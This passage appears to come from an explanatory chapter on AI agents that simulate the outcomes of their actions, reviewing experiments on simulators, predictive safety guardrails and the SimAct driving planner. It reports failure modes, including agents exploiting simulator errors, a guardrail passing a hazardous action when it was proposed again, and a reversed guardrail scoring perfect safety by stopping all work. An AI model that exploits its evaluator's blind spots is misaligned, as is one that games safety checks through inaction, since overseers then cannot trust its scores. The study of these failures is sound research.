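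Stronger models still make many errors, even when predicting a single step. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models could predict the result of one action after a recorded history. The best, GPT-6 Astra, was right on 49.6 percent of 1,632 items. On average, the models were right 43.5 percent of the time when the action changed nothing, but only 5.1 percent of the time when it changed something it did not name. Deleting the logs has this kind of unnamed effect, because it harms an audit that the command does not mention. The low figure partly reflects the test's design, since nearly all of these items were long artificial audits in which a single wrong value made the whole answer wrong. GPT-6 Astra still answered 34.3 percent of them correctly.

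### Shorter rollouts and fresh observations

The simplest way to limit compounding errors is to simulate fewer steps ahead. *DRILL* (2026) trained robot policies in imagined rollouts and tested several horizons. With an existing method, the score fell from 67.4 at 20 steps to 49.8 at 200. With the paper's best method, it rose from 74.4 at 20 steps to 83.4 at 100, then fell to 78.6 at 200. A better-trained model can therefore use a longer horizon, but only up to a point.

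A simulation with a short horizon also misses any harm that comes later, as it did when the disk agent looked only one hour ahead. Similarly, *LongForcing* (2026) points out that testing a model on short rollouts cannot detect a failure that first appears after they end. For example, a model that passes a 20-step test may go wrong at step 30.

Replanning helps because each real observation replaces a prediction. If the agent with 98 percent accuracy per step observes its surroundings every five steps, each stretch of prediction is right about 90 percent of the time. In WebShop, most of the drift came from search results, which the simulator could not predict. When Li and colleagues supplied real ones, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o rose from 56 percent to nearly 100. An agent can do something similar by actually carrying out harmless steps, such as searches, and simulating only irreversible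 ones, such as a purchase or deletion. It still has to rely on the model to predict what happens after an irreversible step.

### Harms too rare to appear

Even a perfect model can miss a rare harm if the agent runs it too few times. If an action has risk p, the probability that n independent rollouts all turn out harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound on the risk after n clean rollouts:

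p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

*R-BED* (2026) reports that it takes 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials to bring the bound below 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001, respectively. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The simulator on Winfield's robot ran 600 times faster than real time. At that speed, it would need more than eight minutes to run 30,000 ten-second rollouts for a single action, but the robot had half a second to simulate all thirty of its possible actions.

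With fewer runs, a clean record is weak evidence about a rare harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two possible harm rates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. Someone who thought them equally likely and then saw 520 clean tests should still give the higher rate a probability of 44 percent.

A bound on the risk of one attempt also does not carry over directly to many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an outcome that requires four steps in order, each tested ten times without success. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, these tests show with 97.5 percent confidence that it can make at least 169 attempts before the risk of the outcome exceeds 1 percent. If the agent keeps its progress between attempts, the same tests support only 10.

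Some simulators predict only the most likely outcome, so they would miss even a common harm. After deletion, the disk agent's audit passes with probability 0.855, so such a simulator would predict success every time and report no risk.

Learned simulators can anticipate some events more extreme than any in their records, at least in a field like weather forecasting, which has decades of data and well-understood physics. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that AI models that forecast probabilities beat conventional models on record-breaking heat. An early assessment of AI forecasts had concluded that learned models are structurally limited in predicting record-breaking extremes. *Beyond the record* (2026) objects that the models in that assessment each gave a single forecast. Even a perfect forecast of the average will underestimate the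 events that turn out to be extreme, so a fairer test is whether a model gives such events a realistic probability.

### When the model itself is wrong

The 3/n bound limits the risk in the simulation, and it applies to the real world only if the simulation produces harm as often as the real world does. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the model omits a mechanism that causes harm in 5 percent of cases. That possibility alone adds a risk of 5 in 10,000, which is five times the bound of 1 in 10,000 given by 30,000 rollouts without harm.

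*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for replay from saved states. Suppose the probability of any event in a restored run differs from its probability in a live run by at most γ. The estimated probability of harm can then be wrong by up to γ times the share of cases that had to be rerun, and more reruns do not reduce this error. If γ is 0.01 and half the cases need rerunning, the error can be as large as 0.005, which is 50 times a target of 1 in 10,000.

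### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling reduces the number of rollouts by simulating the dangerous conditions more often than they occur. Suppose an action causes harm only during a power cut, which has probability 0.001, and then in one case out of ten. The risk is 1 in 10,000. The agent can simulate a power cut in half its rollouts and multiply each harm it sees by 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 to correct for this. Out of 2,000 rollouts, about 100 will end in harm, and the estimate is

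100 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.0001

The standard error is about a tenth of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about a million rollouts to match that precision. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) applies rare-event sampling to the weather, where running ordinary simulations until extremes occur also takes a lot of computation.

The method requires someone to know which events make the action dangerous and how often they happen. If power cuts are really three times as common as the model assumes, the estimated risk will be a third of what it should be. If the action is also dangerous when two programs write to the same file, and the simulator doesn't include that case, more sampling will not reveal the danger.

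### Why most warnings can be false

A check that is usually right can still give mostly false warnings when harm is rare. Suppose that 1 percent of an agent's actions are harmful and that a predictive guardrail detects 80 percent of those, with false alarms on 5 percent of harmless actions. For 10,000 actions, the results would be:

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 80 | 20 |
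| Harmless actions | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 80 of the 575 warnings, or 14 percent, are true. The guardrail classifies 94.9 percent of all actions correctly, while one that never warned would classify 99 percent correctly and prevent no harm. Accuracy is therefore a misleading way to compare guardrails.

Benchmarks often hide this problem because harmful cases make up a far larger share of them than of ordinary use. About half of SafetyDrift's test runs seem to have been unsafe. If only 1 percent had been, about 21 percent of DreamGuard's warnings would be correct, given its detection and false-alarm rates on those runs. With its rates on ASSE-Security and the same 1 percent of unsafe runs, 7 percent of its warnings would be correct.

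Saban and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how well language models predict errors when used as simulators. The models predicted an error for 1.2 percent of the actions that went through, and predicted the right response 53 percent of the time when the environment returned an error or blocked the action. If the same rates held for harm, and 1 percent of actions were harmful, 31 percent of warnings would be correct, but the agent would miss nearly half of the harms. The real figures could be quite different, because an error message is not the same as harm and almost all the error cases came from short, simple items.

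Acting on a warning may be worthwhile even when most warnings are false. If 14 percent of the disk agent's warnings are true and a failed audit counts as a loss of 100, ignoring a warning has an expected loss of 14. Asking the owner counts as a loss of 6, so the agent should ask whenever asking would prevent the failure. This comparison requires a calibrated probability, meaning that harm follows about 14 percent of the warnings that the agent rates at 0.14. Designers can calibrate a guardrail by comparing its past scores with what happened, but the result depends on the share of harmful actions in those records. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 actions, they would need records of about a million actions to see 100 examples.

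A second check can remove many false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If the agent used two such checks, each as accurate as the one in the table, and warned only when both flagged an action, it would detect 64 of the 100 harmful actions with about 25 false alarms, so 72 percent of warnings would be true. But a second check that makes exactly the same mistakes as the first changes nothing. *R-BED* recommends bounds that allow for any degree of overlap between the checks' mistakes unless there is evidence that they are independent. Two prompts to the same language model would probably lead to many of the same mistakes.

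### The action that looks safest

What-if simulation introduces another error when the agent compares its options and chooses the one with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose ten candidate actions all have a true risk of 0.05, and the agent estimates each from 100 rollouts, with a standard error of about 0.02. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the ten estimates is on average about 1.5 standard errors too low. The chosen action therefore appears to have a risk of about 0.02, though it is no safer than the others. With 100 candidates, the lowest estimate would be on average 2.5 standard errors too low.

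A safety threshold does not prevent this. If the limit is 0.02, at least one of the ten actions will pass about half the time, even though the true risk of all ten exceeds it. The agent also tends to choose the actions for which its model's errors are largest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this model exploitation. In an extreme example from ALFWorld, an agent that searches for a way to succeed will find the "put" command that works only in the simulator.

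Repeated checking can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues let agents in WebShop test a purchase in the simulator and buy only if it predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7 to 33.3 percent, but with up to 50 it was 25.6 percent. Four of the seven agents did best with a limit of two or four checks, though all seven did better with 50 than with none. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks lead the agent into situations unlike the simulator's training data. More checks also give the simulator more chances to approve a bad purchase by mistake, which could produce the same pattern. If it wrongly approves a bad purchase one time in five, and its errors are independent, a bad purchase has a 36 percent chance of being approved at least once in two checks and an 89 percent chance in ten.

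If the errors come from too few rollouts, the agent can simulate the chosen action again and use only the new results. The new estimate has no selection bias because it did not influence the choice. This does not help if the model is wrong, since every new rollout contains the same mistake. In that case, calibration can correct part of the bias by moving each estimate towards the average. If the true risks vary as much as the errors do, the best correction is to move each estimate halfway, so an estimate of 0.02 among actions averaging 0.05 becomes 0.035. The designer has to know how large the errors usually are, which requires records of past predictions and their outcomes.

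An ensemble, a group of models trained separately, is another way to detect model errors. The agent can average the models' estimates, distrust an action on which they disagree, or use the highest risk estimate, as Bengio's committee does. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) considers five models too few for long rollouts and uses 100. But adding models helps little if they make the same errors. Averaging five models cuts the standard deviation of the error by 55 percent if their errors are independent. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, five models cut it by only 23 percent and a hundred by 29 percent. Models trained on the same records may also agree on a wrong prediction, in which case comparing them does not reveal the error.

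## Whether agents decide better when they can simulate

Even a correct forecast improves a decision only if the agent asks for it, understands it and lets it change the choice. In the disk example, suppose a perfect simulator predicts whether tonight's audit will need the logs. If the audit won't need them, the agent should delete them, with an expected loss of 5. If it will, the agent should wait, with an expected loss of 11. The audit needs the logs one night in ten, so the average loss with the forecast is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 11 = 5.6, compared with 8.9 for archiving without one.

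The simulator therefore reduces the average loss by 3.3 a night if the agent always uses it correctly. An agent that reads a forecast as its opposite will wait when it could safely delete, and delete when the audit needs the logs, for an average loss of 19.9. If it misreads 15 percent of forecasts this way, the reduction falls to 1.2. If it misreads more than 23 percent, it would do better without the simulator. An agent that misreads 15 percent and consults the simulator on only one night in five reduces its average loss by about 0.2 a night.

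Comparing agents with and without a simulator is not enough to distinguish these failures. In several 2026 experiments, researchers could distinguish them because they controlled what the forecast contained or how the agent had to use it.

### Agents with an exact simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) ruled out simulator errors as an explanation by using an exact copy of the environment as the simulator. They tested nine vision-language models, which take both images and text, on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding an object in a house, moving blocks with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. On each turn, the agent could either act or try up to three actions in the simulator, which returned pictures of what would happen.

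Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. In one it had no information about the simulator, in another it could choose whether to use it, and in the third its instructions required a simulation before every action. The published rates are consistent with 684 episodes per model in each condition.

| Model | Episodes with a simulation, when optional | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Success with compulsory simulation |
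|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 66.1% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53.2% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.1% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

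With optional access, six of the nine models did worse. Llama-4 Maverick, which simulated in almost every episode, had the largest drop. About 79 of its episodes succeeded only with the simulator and 134 only without it, a gap too large for chance alone to explain. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the result changed in about 139 episodes, but the model called the simulator in only 45, so at least 94 of the changes must have come from chance or from the longer instructions that described the simulator.

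Agents used simulation even less for questions about images, where a video generator produced the predicted scenes. Five of the nine models called it for fewer than 1 percent of the questions, and GPT-5 never did. Average accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

Qian and colleagues report that agents also misused about 15 percent of the predictions they received. To find out what went wrong, they had GPT-4o compare runs with and without the simulator. Its main explanation matched the researchers' own in 82 percent of 60 cases. In the agent tasks, models often repeated the same moves or kept replanning without making progress. In the image questions, they tended to ask for a picture of their first guess instead of comparing several possibilities, and the generator could produce a convincing picture even if the guess was wrong.

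The results for compulsory simulation are weaker evidence about foresight than they seem, because an episode ended after 15 turns and every simulation used one. GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in 14.4 turns, which left about two turns for real moves. The limit probably also hurt some agents that could choose whether to simulate. Llama-4 Maverick spent 4.8 of its 11.8 turns simulating, leaving about seven for real moves, compared with 9.6 without the simulator. GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 9.3 turns without the simulator to 11.0 with optional access and 14.4 with compulsory use, although Qian and colleagues see no meaningful difference in the number of turns between conditions.

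On the frozen lake, where episodes are short, GPT-5 simulated only 1.7 times on average when simulation was compulsory. It succeeded in 58 of 64 episodes, compared with 49 without a simulator. A capable model with turns to spare may therefore benefit from simulation, but this result comes from one of four tasks and a small sample of 64 episodes.

### A placebo test for imagined outcomes

Most agents have no exact copy of their surroundings. Many, including WebDreamer, rely on self-simulation, in which the language model predicts in writing what an action would do. Earlier tests compared this method with making no prediction, so they could not show whether the prediction itself helped or whether any extra text about each action would have helped as much.

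Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, separated the two with an experiment designed like a placebo-controlled drug trial. Their agent played ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks from the previous section. Its planner attaches a short note to each candidate action, a language model reads the note and rates the action from 1 to 9, and the agent takes the action with the highest rating. Chen and Chen kept the planner the same throughout and changed only the notes.

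The experiment tested three models on 1,590 decisions. Each decision had four candidate actions, one of which the agent could not carry out at that moment, such as taking an object from a shelf it had already left. Given the location of every object, a planning program calculated which action led to the goal in the fewest steps. A random choice would be right about 26 percent of the time. The table shows accuracy without notes and the change, in percentage points, with each kind of note.

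| Note beside each action | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral text of the same length | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Purpose of the action, without a prediction | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Self-simulation | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Self-simulation of a different action | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True next observation | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| True outcome reversed | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |

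The models used the notes, since true observations improved their choices and false ones made them worse. The models' own predictions had almost no effect on their choices.

One of Llama's decisions shows how a self-simulation can mislead. The agent stood at a garbage can where it had just seen the CD it needed. Without notes, it gave the correct move, taking the CD, the highest rating, 7.34. It then simulated going to the garbage can, a useless move because it was already there, and predicted that it would arrive and find the CD. The rating of that move rose from 6.82 to 7.47, the highest of any move. When the note instead contained the game's real response, "Nothing happens", the rating fell to 5.04.

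Llama often made this kind of mistake, describing 86 percent of the impossible actions as successful. The two larger models did so for only about a quarter of them, but their better predictions rarely changed a choice. They were most likely to predict a failure correctly when they had already given the impossible action the lowest rating without any note.

Predictions from a more knowledgeable model did help. Notes written by Qwen raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points, while notes written by Llama lowered Qwen's by 3.3. This may be one reason SafePred, whose predictions came from a larger model, helped a GPT-4o agent in its developers' tests. An agent that uses the same model to act and to predict gets no outside knowledge from its predictions.

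### Wrong predictions that help over a whole game

Chen and Chen then had the two larger models play 134 new games of up to 40 steps each, and this time self-simulation helped. In the first row of the table, the agent took the action it would normally take. In the other rows, it proposed up to four actions and chose the one with the highest rating.

| Method | Games won by Qwen 27B | Games won by Gemma 31B |
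|---|---|---|
| Usual action, no comparison | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| Comparison without notes | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| Purpose of each action | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| What the agent last saw at the destination | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| Self-simulation of a different action | 76.1% | not tested |
| Self-simulation | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| True next observation | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Qwen won 12 more games with self-simulation than with the same comparison without notes, and two more than with true observations. Yet most of what it imagined was wrong. When it went to a new place because it had imagined the object there, it found the object only 32 percent of the time.

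The results are consistent because a whole game gives the agent more to remember. Half of the single decisions came within the first three steps or so, when there was little history to overlook. Without notes, a whole game lasted about 17 steps, and the model had to work out from the record what a bare command such as "go to shelf 4" would achieve. A self-simulation gathers that information in a note just before the choice. If the agent has already found the shelf empty, the note will probably describe it as empty. With these notes, the share of Qwen's moves that returned to a place it had already visited fell from 39 to 32 percent.

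In one game, Qwen had to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, it searched shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and the safe, then searched all twelve shelves again and lost. With self-simulation, it imagined watches in several likely places, searched some of those places and some cabinets, found a watch in a drawer, and finished in 16 steps. Only one of the places it had imagined held a watch, and Qwen never went there.

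The two tests also reward guesses differently. For a single decision, only the shortest route counts as correct, and the program that calculates it has the location of every object. A sensible guess about where a watch is gets no credit if the watch is somewhere else. Over a whole game, the agent can recover from a wrong guess. Qwen's first visits to places without notes revealed the object 16 percent of the time, and its guesses were right about twice as often.

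Notes that made no predictions and only repeated what the agent had last seen at each destination produced two thirds of Qwen's gain. Chen and Chen conclude that self-simulation mainly restates what the agent already knows. The comparison may slightly overstate the value of restating. The models saw only the last ten steps of the game, so if the notes drew on the whole game, they sometimes contained information the models could no longer see.

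The evidence is weaker for Gemma. Self-simulation raised its success by 6.0 points, but comparing actions without notes had lowered it by 6.7, so the result was about the same as if it had taken its usual action. Each model also played each version of the test only once.

A restatement may not help an agent avoid harms it has no information about. Suppose the disk agent read about the overnight audit thirty steps ago. Writing down what would follow from deleting the logs might remind it of the audit. If it has never come across the audit, it could write a plausible prediction that omits the deletion's effect on the audit, which is the only consequence that matters here.

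### Advice and blocking

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* asks how much influence a forecast should have over an agent. The researchers compared three levels:

- **No prediction.** The agent acts on its own reasoning.
- **Advice.** The agent may ask a language model to predict the risks of an action, and can then keep the action or change it.
- **Blocking.** A guardrail modelled on SafePred blocks any action whose predicted risk is too high and asks the agent to revise it.

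The experiments used two environments. HarnessAudit contains digital workflows, such as publishing a report, with rules about permissions and private information. IS-Bench contains simulated household tasks with physical hazards. Four models acted as agents, and each made its own predictions. The table gives the results for no prediction, advice and blocking, in that order. The workflow figures are scores out of 100, and the last column is the percentage of household tasks completed with safety confirmed.

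| Agent | Workflows: safety adherence | Workflows: task completion | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 73.4 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 84.4 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 24.2 → 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 70.1 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 20.0 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 62.5 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 84.2 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 28.9 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 75.1 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 83.3 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 22.0 → 26.0 |

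In the workflows, blocking raised safety adherence by 2.7 to 10.1 points for all four agents. As a result, task completion fell by 1.2 to 8.4 points for three of them. Advice raised adherence for two agents and lowered it for the other two.

In the household tasks, Gemini's rate of safe success was 12.6 points higher with blocking than without it, but the other three agents' rates were lower. Some of these differences mean little. GPT-5.6 Terra never asked for advice in these tasks, yet its rate of safe success was 5.5 points lower when advice was available. That drop must be due to chance or the change in its instructions, and either could equally explain the smaller changes in the same column. Gemini's gain and GLM's loss of 7.1 points are more likely to be effects of blocking.

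The pattern for Qwen was the same with a different predictor. In the workflows, blocking raised Qwen's adherence by 2.7 points when Gemini made the predictions and by 3.7 when DeepSeek did, while advice lowered it by 5.9 and 4.8 points, respectively.

Agents seldom acted more safely after getting advice. They asked for it in 25 to 47 percent of workflow runs and in at most 16 percent of household runs. In the workflows, they usually changed their next action after receiving advice, but they replaced an unsafe action with a safe one in at most 20 percent of cases.

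The agents' written reasoning suggests that advice can do harm by reassuring an agent about a risky action. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The forecast gave a risk of zero, which the agent took as confirmation. It filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule. Agents without a predictor sometimes noticed dangers themselves. One switched off an electric fan before cleaning it because it foresaw the risk of a shock.

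Blocking also required far more computation. An average workflow task used about 135,000 tokens without predictions, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with blocking. An average household task used about 45,000, 46,000 and 141,000 tokens, respectively.

### Risks that the predictors missed

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* also tests the forecasts separately from the agents' decisions. Seven models read the beginning of a recorded run and predicted whether the current action, or one of the next few, would break a rule. The forecasts covered up to six actions in the workflows and up to three in the household tasks.

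Several models detected a much smaller share of the risks beyond the current action than of the risks in the current action, even when their overall accuracy stayed about the same. Most actions were harmless, so missing more of the risks had little effect on accuracy. Some models' detection rates recovered at later steps. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, kept a fairly stable detection rate when it judged later risks directly.

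The test requires more prediction than a guardrail may need. To label the fourth action correctly, a model has to predict what the agent will do before then. If it correctly predicts that the agent will publish private names but places this one step too early, the error counts as both a false alarm and a missed risk. A guardrail with access to the agent's plan would have an easier task.

### Wrong explanations and reversed verdicts

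To see whether agents use what a forecast contains, the researchers altered the guardrail's predictions. Four of their five alterations removed or damaged the explanation but kept the judgement of whether the action was risky. The fifth reversed the judgement as well. In a separate condition, they replaced the forecast with the real result of running the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. These are the workflow results for Qwen3.5-27B:

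| Basis for the guardrail's response | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Same judgement, unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed judgement | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Real result from the sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* cites the third and fourth rows as evidence that a safety gain need not come from faithful use of the prediction. That is right, but the two rows have different explanations. With unrelated text, the guardrail could still block the actions it had flagged as risky, so this result shows that blocking can work without a useful explanation, not that a wrong forecast works as well as a right one.

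The explanation mattered more for completing the task. Without it, the agent knew that the guardrail had blocked its action but not what to change, and completion fell by 10.5 points. This supports the earlier suggestion that much of SafePred's benefit came from its guidance. For Gemini, unrelated explanations lowered safety adherence as well as completion.

The reversed guardrail blocked actions it had classified as safe and allowed those it had classified as risky. Because most actions are harmless, the agent could do little, and an agent that does little breaks few rules. With the same reversal, Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety adherence but only 4.7 for task completion. A guardrail can therefore get a high safety score just by preventing the agent from doing its task.

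Replacing the forecast with the sandbox result hardly changed safety adherence for Qwen or GLM, so errors in predicting the next step were apparently not what limited these two agents. For Gemini, the sandbox raised adherence from 72.2 to 82.4 and completion from 88.2 to 89.7, so a more accurate predictor probably would have helped it. Even the sandbox shows only the result of the action it runs. The agent may still break a rule several steps later, or one that the available checks do not cover.

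In one household run, the guardrail allowed an action it had earlier blocked, although the hazard had not changed. An agent was about to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor still identified the strip as live but rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The guardrail let the action through, and the run failed its safety check.

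### SimAct

The best evidence that simulation can improve agents' decisions comes from a system that gives them little choice but to simulate. *DynaDrive-Bench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that organise a person's day of driving. The agent decides when to leave, which route to take, and where to park, charge or refuel, while a simulated city produces traffic jams, crashes and full car parks.

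A day scores 0 if someone fails to get home, an errand remains undone, or the car has too little energy for the next morning. Otherwise, the score depends on the cost of the day in time, lateness and money, compared with a reference plan made with full knowledge of what would happen:

score = 100 × 2^(−extra cost / 10%)

A day that costs 20 percent more than the reference scores 25, and one that costs no more scores 100.

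Agents without a simulator often misjudged the outcome of a plan. The Claude models left as early as possible and made users wait about an hour before fixed appointments. Other agents came home with too little fuel for the next day's commute, even though their notes mentioned it.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, SimAct, works as follows:

1. The agent writes up to four complete plans for the rest of the day.
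2. The environment plays each plan to the end in a copy of the city. The copy contains usual traffic, announced closures and crashes the agent has already seen, but no future surprises.
3. The agent receives the predicted lateness, waiting time, spending and remaining energy for each plan. The system recommends the cheapest plan that completes the day.
4. The agent follows the recommendation or overrides it, one action at a time. It must simulate again when the day departs from the plan, and the system refuses to let it give up while a simulated plan still succeeds.

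All eight agents improved over the same 144 days, by 7.9 to 24.2 points. The mean score rose from 34.6 to 48.2. Claude Opus 5.5 gained the most, from 38.3 to 62.5. Across 1,152 runs, the number that failed only because of the next day's energy fell from 94 to 17.

Hu and colleagues also tested partial versions of SimAct. GPT-6 Sol ran only some of them.

| Version | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
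|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 29.6 | 27.5 | 50.7 |
| Agent predicts the results itself | 24.1 | 34.0 | not tested |
| Simulator without a recommendation | 32.2 | 41.2 | not tested |
| Full SimAct | 37.5 | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| Recommendation compulsory | 39.4 | 39.3 | 40.6 |

Agents scored 7 to 8 points higher with the simulator than with their own predictions. This agrees with the placebo test, in which information from outside the model helped and its own predictions did not, although GPT-6 Luna gained something from its own predictions. DeepSeek often ignored the cheaper plan until SimAct pointed it out, so for that model the recommendation mattered as much as the rollouts. Hu and colleagues ran each version once on the full set of days. When they repeated the ordinary runs on 60 of the days, the scores varied by up to 6 points, so a small gap between two versions may be due to chance.

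Some of the gain comes from SimAct's use of the scoring formula to rank plans, rather than from foresight. An agent without SimAct has to guess how heavily the formula weights a minute of waiting against a minute of lateness. When Hu and colleagues reran three of the agents without these weights in the ranking, the agents' average gain fell from 12.7 to 6.9 points, and DeepSeek's almost disappeared. A one-sentence reminder about the energy reserve, with no simulation, also cut next-day energy failures by 40 to 68 percent in the three agents that received it.

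SimAct also made some agents less punctual. GPT-6 Sol arrived on time for 93 percent of its appointments without SimAct and for 75 percent with it. The agents left later, which reduced waiting by more than it increased lateness. But the simulated city contains no unexpected delays, so a plan with no spare time can look as reliable as one with half an hour to spare. If being late meant missing an organ transplant rather than keeping someone waiting, an agent would need rollouts that included possible crashes.

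### Why simulation helped in one test and not in another

SimAct's agents all improved with an imperfect simulator, while the agents Qian and colleagues tested mostly did no better with a perfect one. The way each system presented its predictions probably accounts for part of the difference. Qian and colleagues' agents had to decide what to simulate, try a few moves at a time and judge from pictures whether they had made progress. SimAct compares complete plans and returns figures such as minutes late. Simulating also used up turns that Qian and colleagues' agents needed for acting.

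The studies also tested different models. The newest GPT model in the earlier study was GPT-5, and it included no Claude or Gemini models, while Hu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody has tested the newer models with the earlier study's optional simulator, or the older models with SimAct, so it is unclear whether newer models are better at deciding when to simulate or whether SimAct succeeds because it takes that decision away from them.

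How closely an agent should follow a forecast seems to depend on what the forecast is used for. Blocking risky actions improved safety adherence for every agent in the workflows, but GPT-6 Sol scored 10 points lower when forced to follow the recommended plan than it did with no simulation. Blocking helps if the forecast can identify a bad action, whereas choosing the whole plan helps only if the forecast is better than the agent's own judgement, and GPT-6 Sol timed its departures better than the forecast did. This favours Winfield's arrangement, in which the simulator rules out dangerous actions and the ordinary controller chooses among the rest, although the household results show that even blocking does not always help.

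The problem is harder when other people are also acting. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models as simulators of Diplomacy, a board game in which players give their orders at the same time. Plans did better in the simulation than in the real game. Choosing among candidate actions helped mainly when the agent knew the other players' orders. Otherwise, considering more candidates raised the predicted gain but not the real one. Similarly, picking the lowest of many noisy risk estimates makes the chosen action look safer than it is.

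Most of the agents in these experiments were not specifically trained to use a simulator. Qian and colleagues think agents will need such training to learn when to simulate and what to ask. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) proposes training the agent to act as its own simulator and predict the meaning of what will happen instead of every detail. The placebo test is a reason for caution about this approach, because self-simulation can improve the agent's decisions only if training adds knowledge that the agent does not already use.

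The experiments also provide little evidence about serious harm. ALFWorld and DynaDrive-Bench measure whether agents do their tasks well, and the agent tasks in Qian and colleagues' study are games and exercises. Only the guardrail experiments measured safety directly, through broken rules and household hazards. These were common enough to appear in ordinary test runs. An agent might learn to use forecasts of these common problems and still dismiss a correct warning about a disaster it has never seen.

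## What happens when the agent is part of its own model

The result of an action often depends on what the agent does next, so to choose well now, the agent has to predict its own later choices. Suppose the disk agent archives the logs, and the disk fills up again a few hours later, before the audit runs. If the agent then deletes old archives to make room, the audit cannot find the logs. Let q be the probability that this happens. The expected loss is 8.9 + 7.6q for archiving and 11.0 for waiting, so waiting becomes the better choice once q exceeds about 0.28.

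SimAct, the driving system in the previous section, simulated complete written plans, so its forecasts held only if the agent followed the plan. An agent that decides as it goes needs a model of how it decides in order to forecast the results of its actions.

### Why an agent cannot simulate itself completely

The agent could simulate itself making the later choice. But if it makes every choice by simulating, the simulated agent also has to simulate itself, and so on. *Towards A Theory-Of-Mind-Inspired Generic Decision-Making Framework* (Polceanu and Buche, 2014) calls this nesting "simulation in the simulation". Without a limit on the number of layers, the agent never finishes. If a decision takes T steps of computation and includes a complete run of the same decision, that run uses all T steps and leaves none for anything else. A faster computer does not help, because the simulated decision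 still needs as many steps as the real one.

Memory sets a similar limit. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that a fully detailed model of the world would include the agent, so the agent's model of itself would have to be as big as the agent.

The agent can still use a simpler model of itself, as people do when they don't buy biscuits because they know they would eat them all. But acting on such a forecast can make it false. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road still under construction, whose builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else. For example, if the disk agent predicts that it will delete the archives, it may mark them as needed and then not delete them.

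### The five-and-ten problem

Self-knowledge causes a stranger problem for an agent that reasons by logical proof. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. It knows its own program and knows that it will get whichever bill it takes. Demski and Garrabrant program the agent to spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it proves such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise, it takes the 10.

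If this agent searches for long enough, it takes the 5, even though one would expect it to take the 10. This is because in standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is, so if the agent does not take the 10, "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true.

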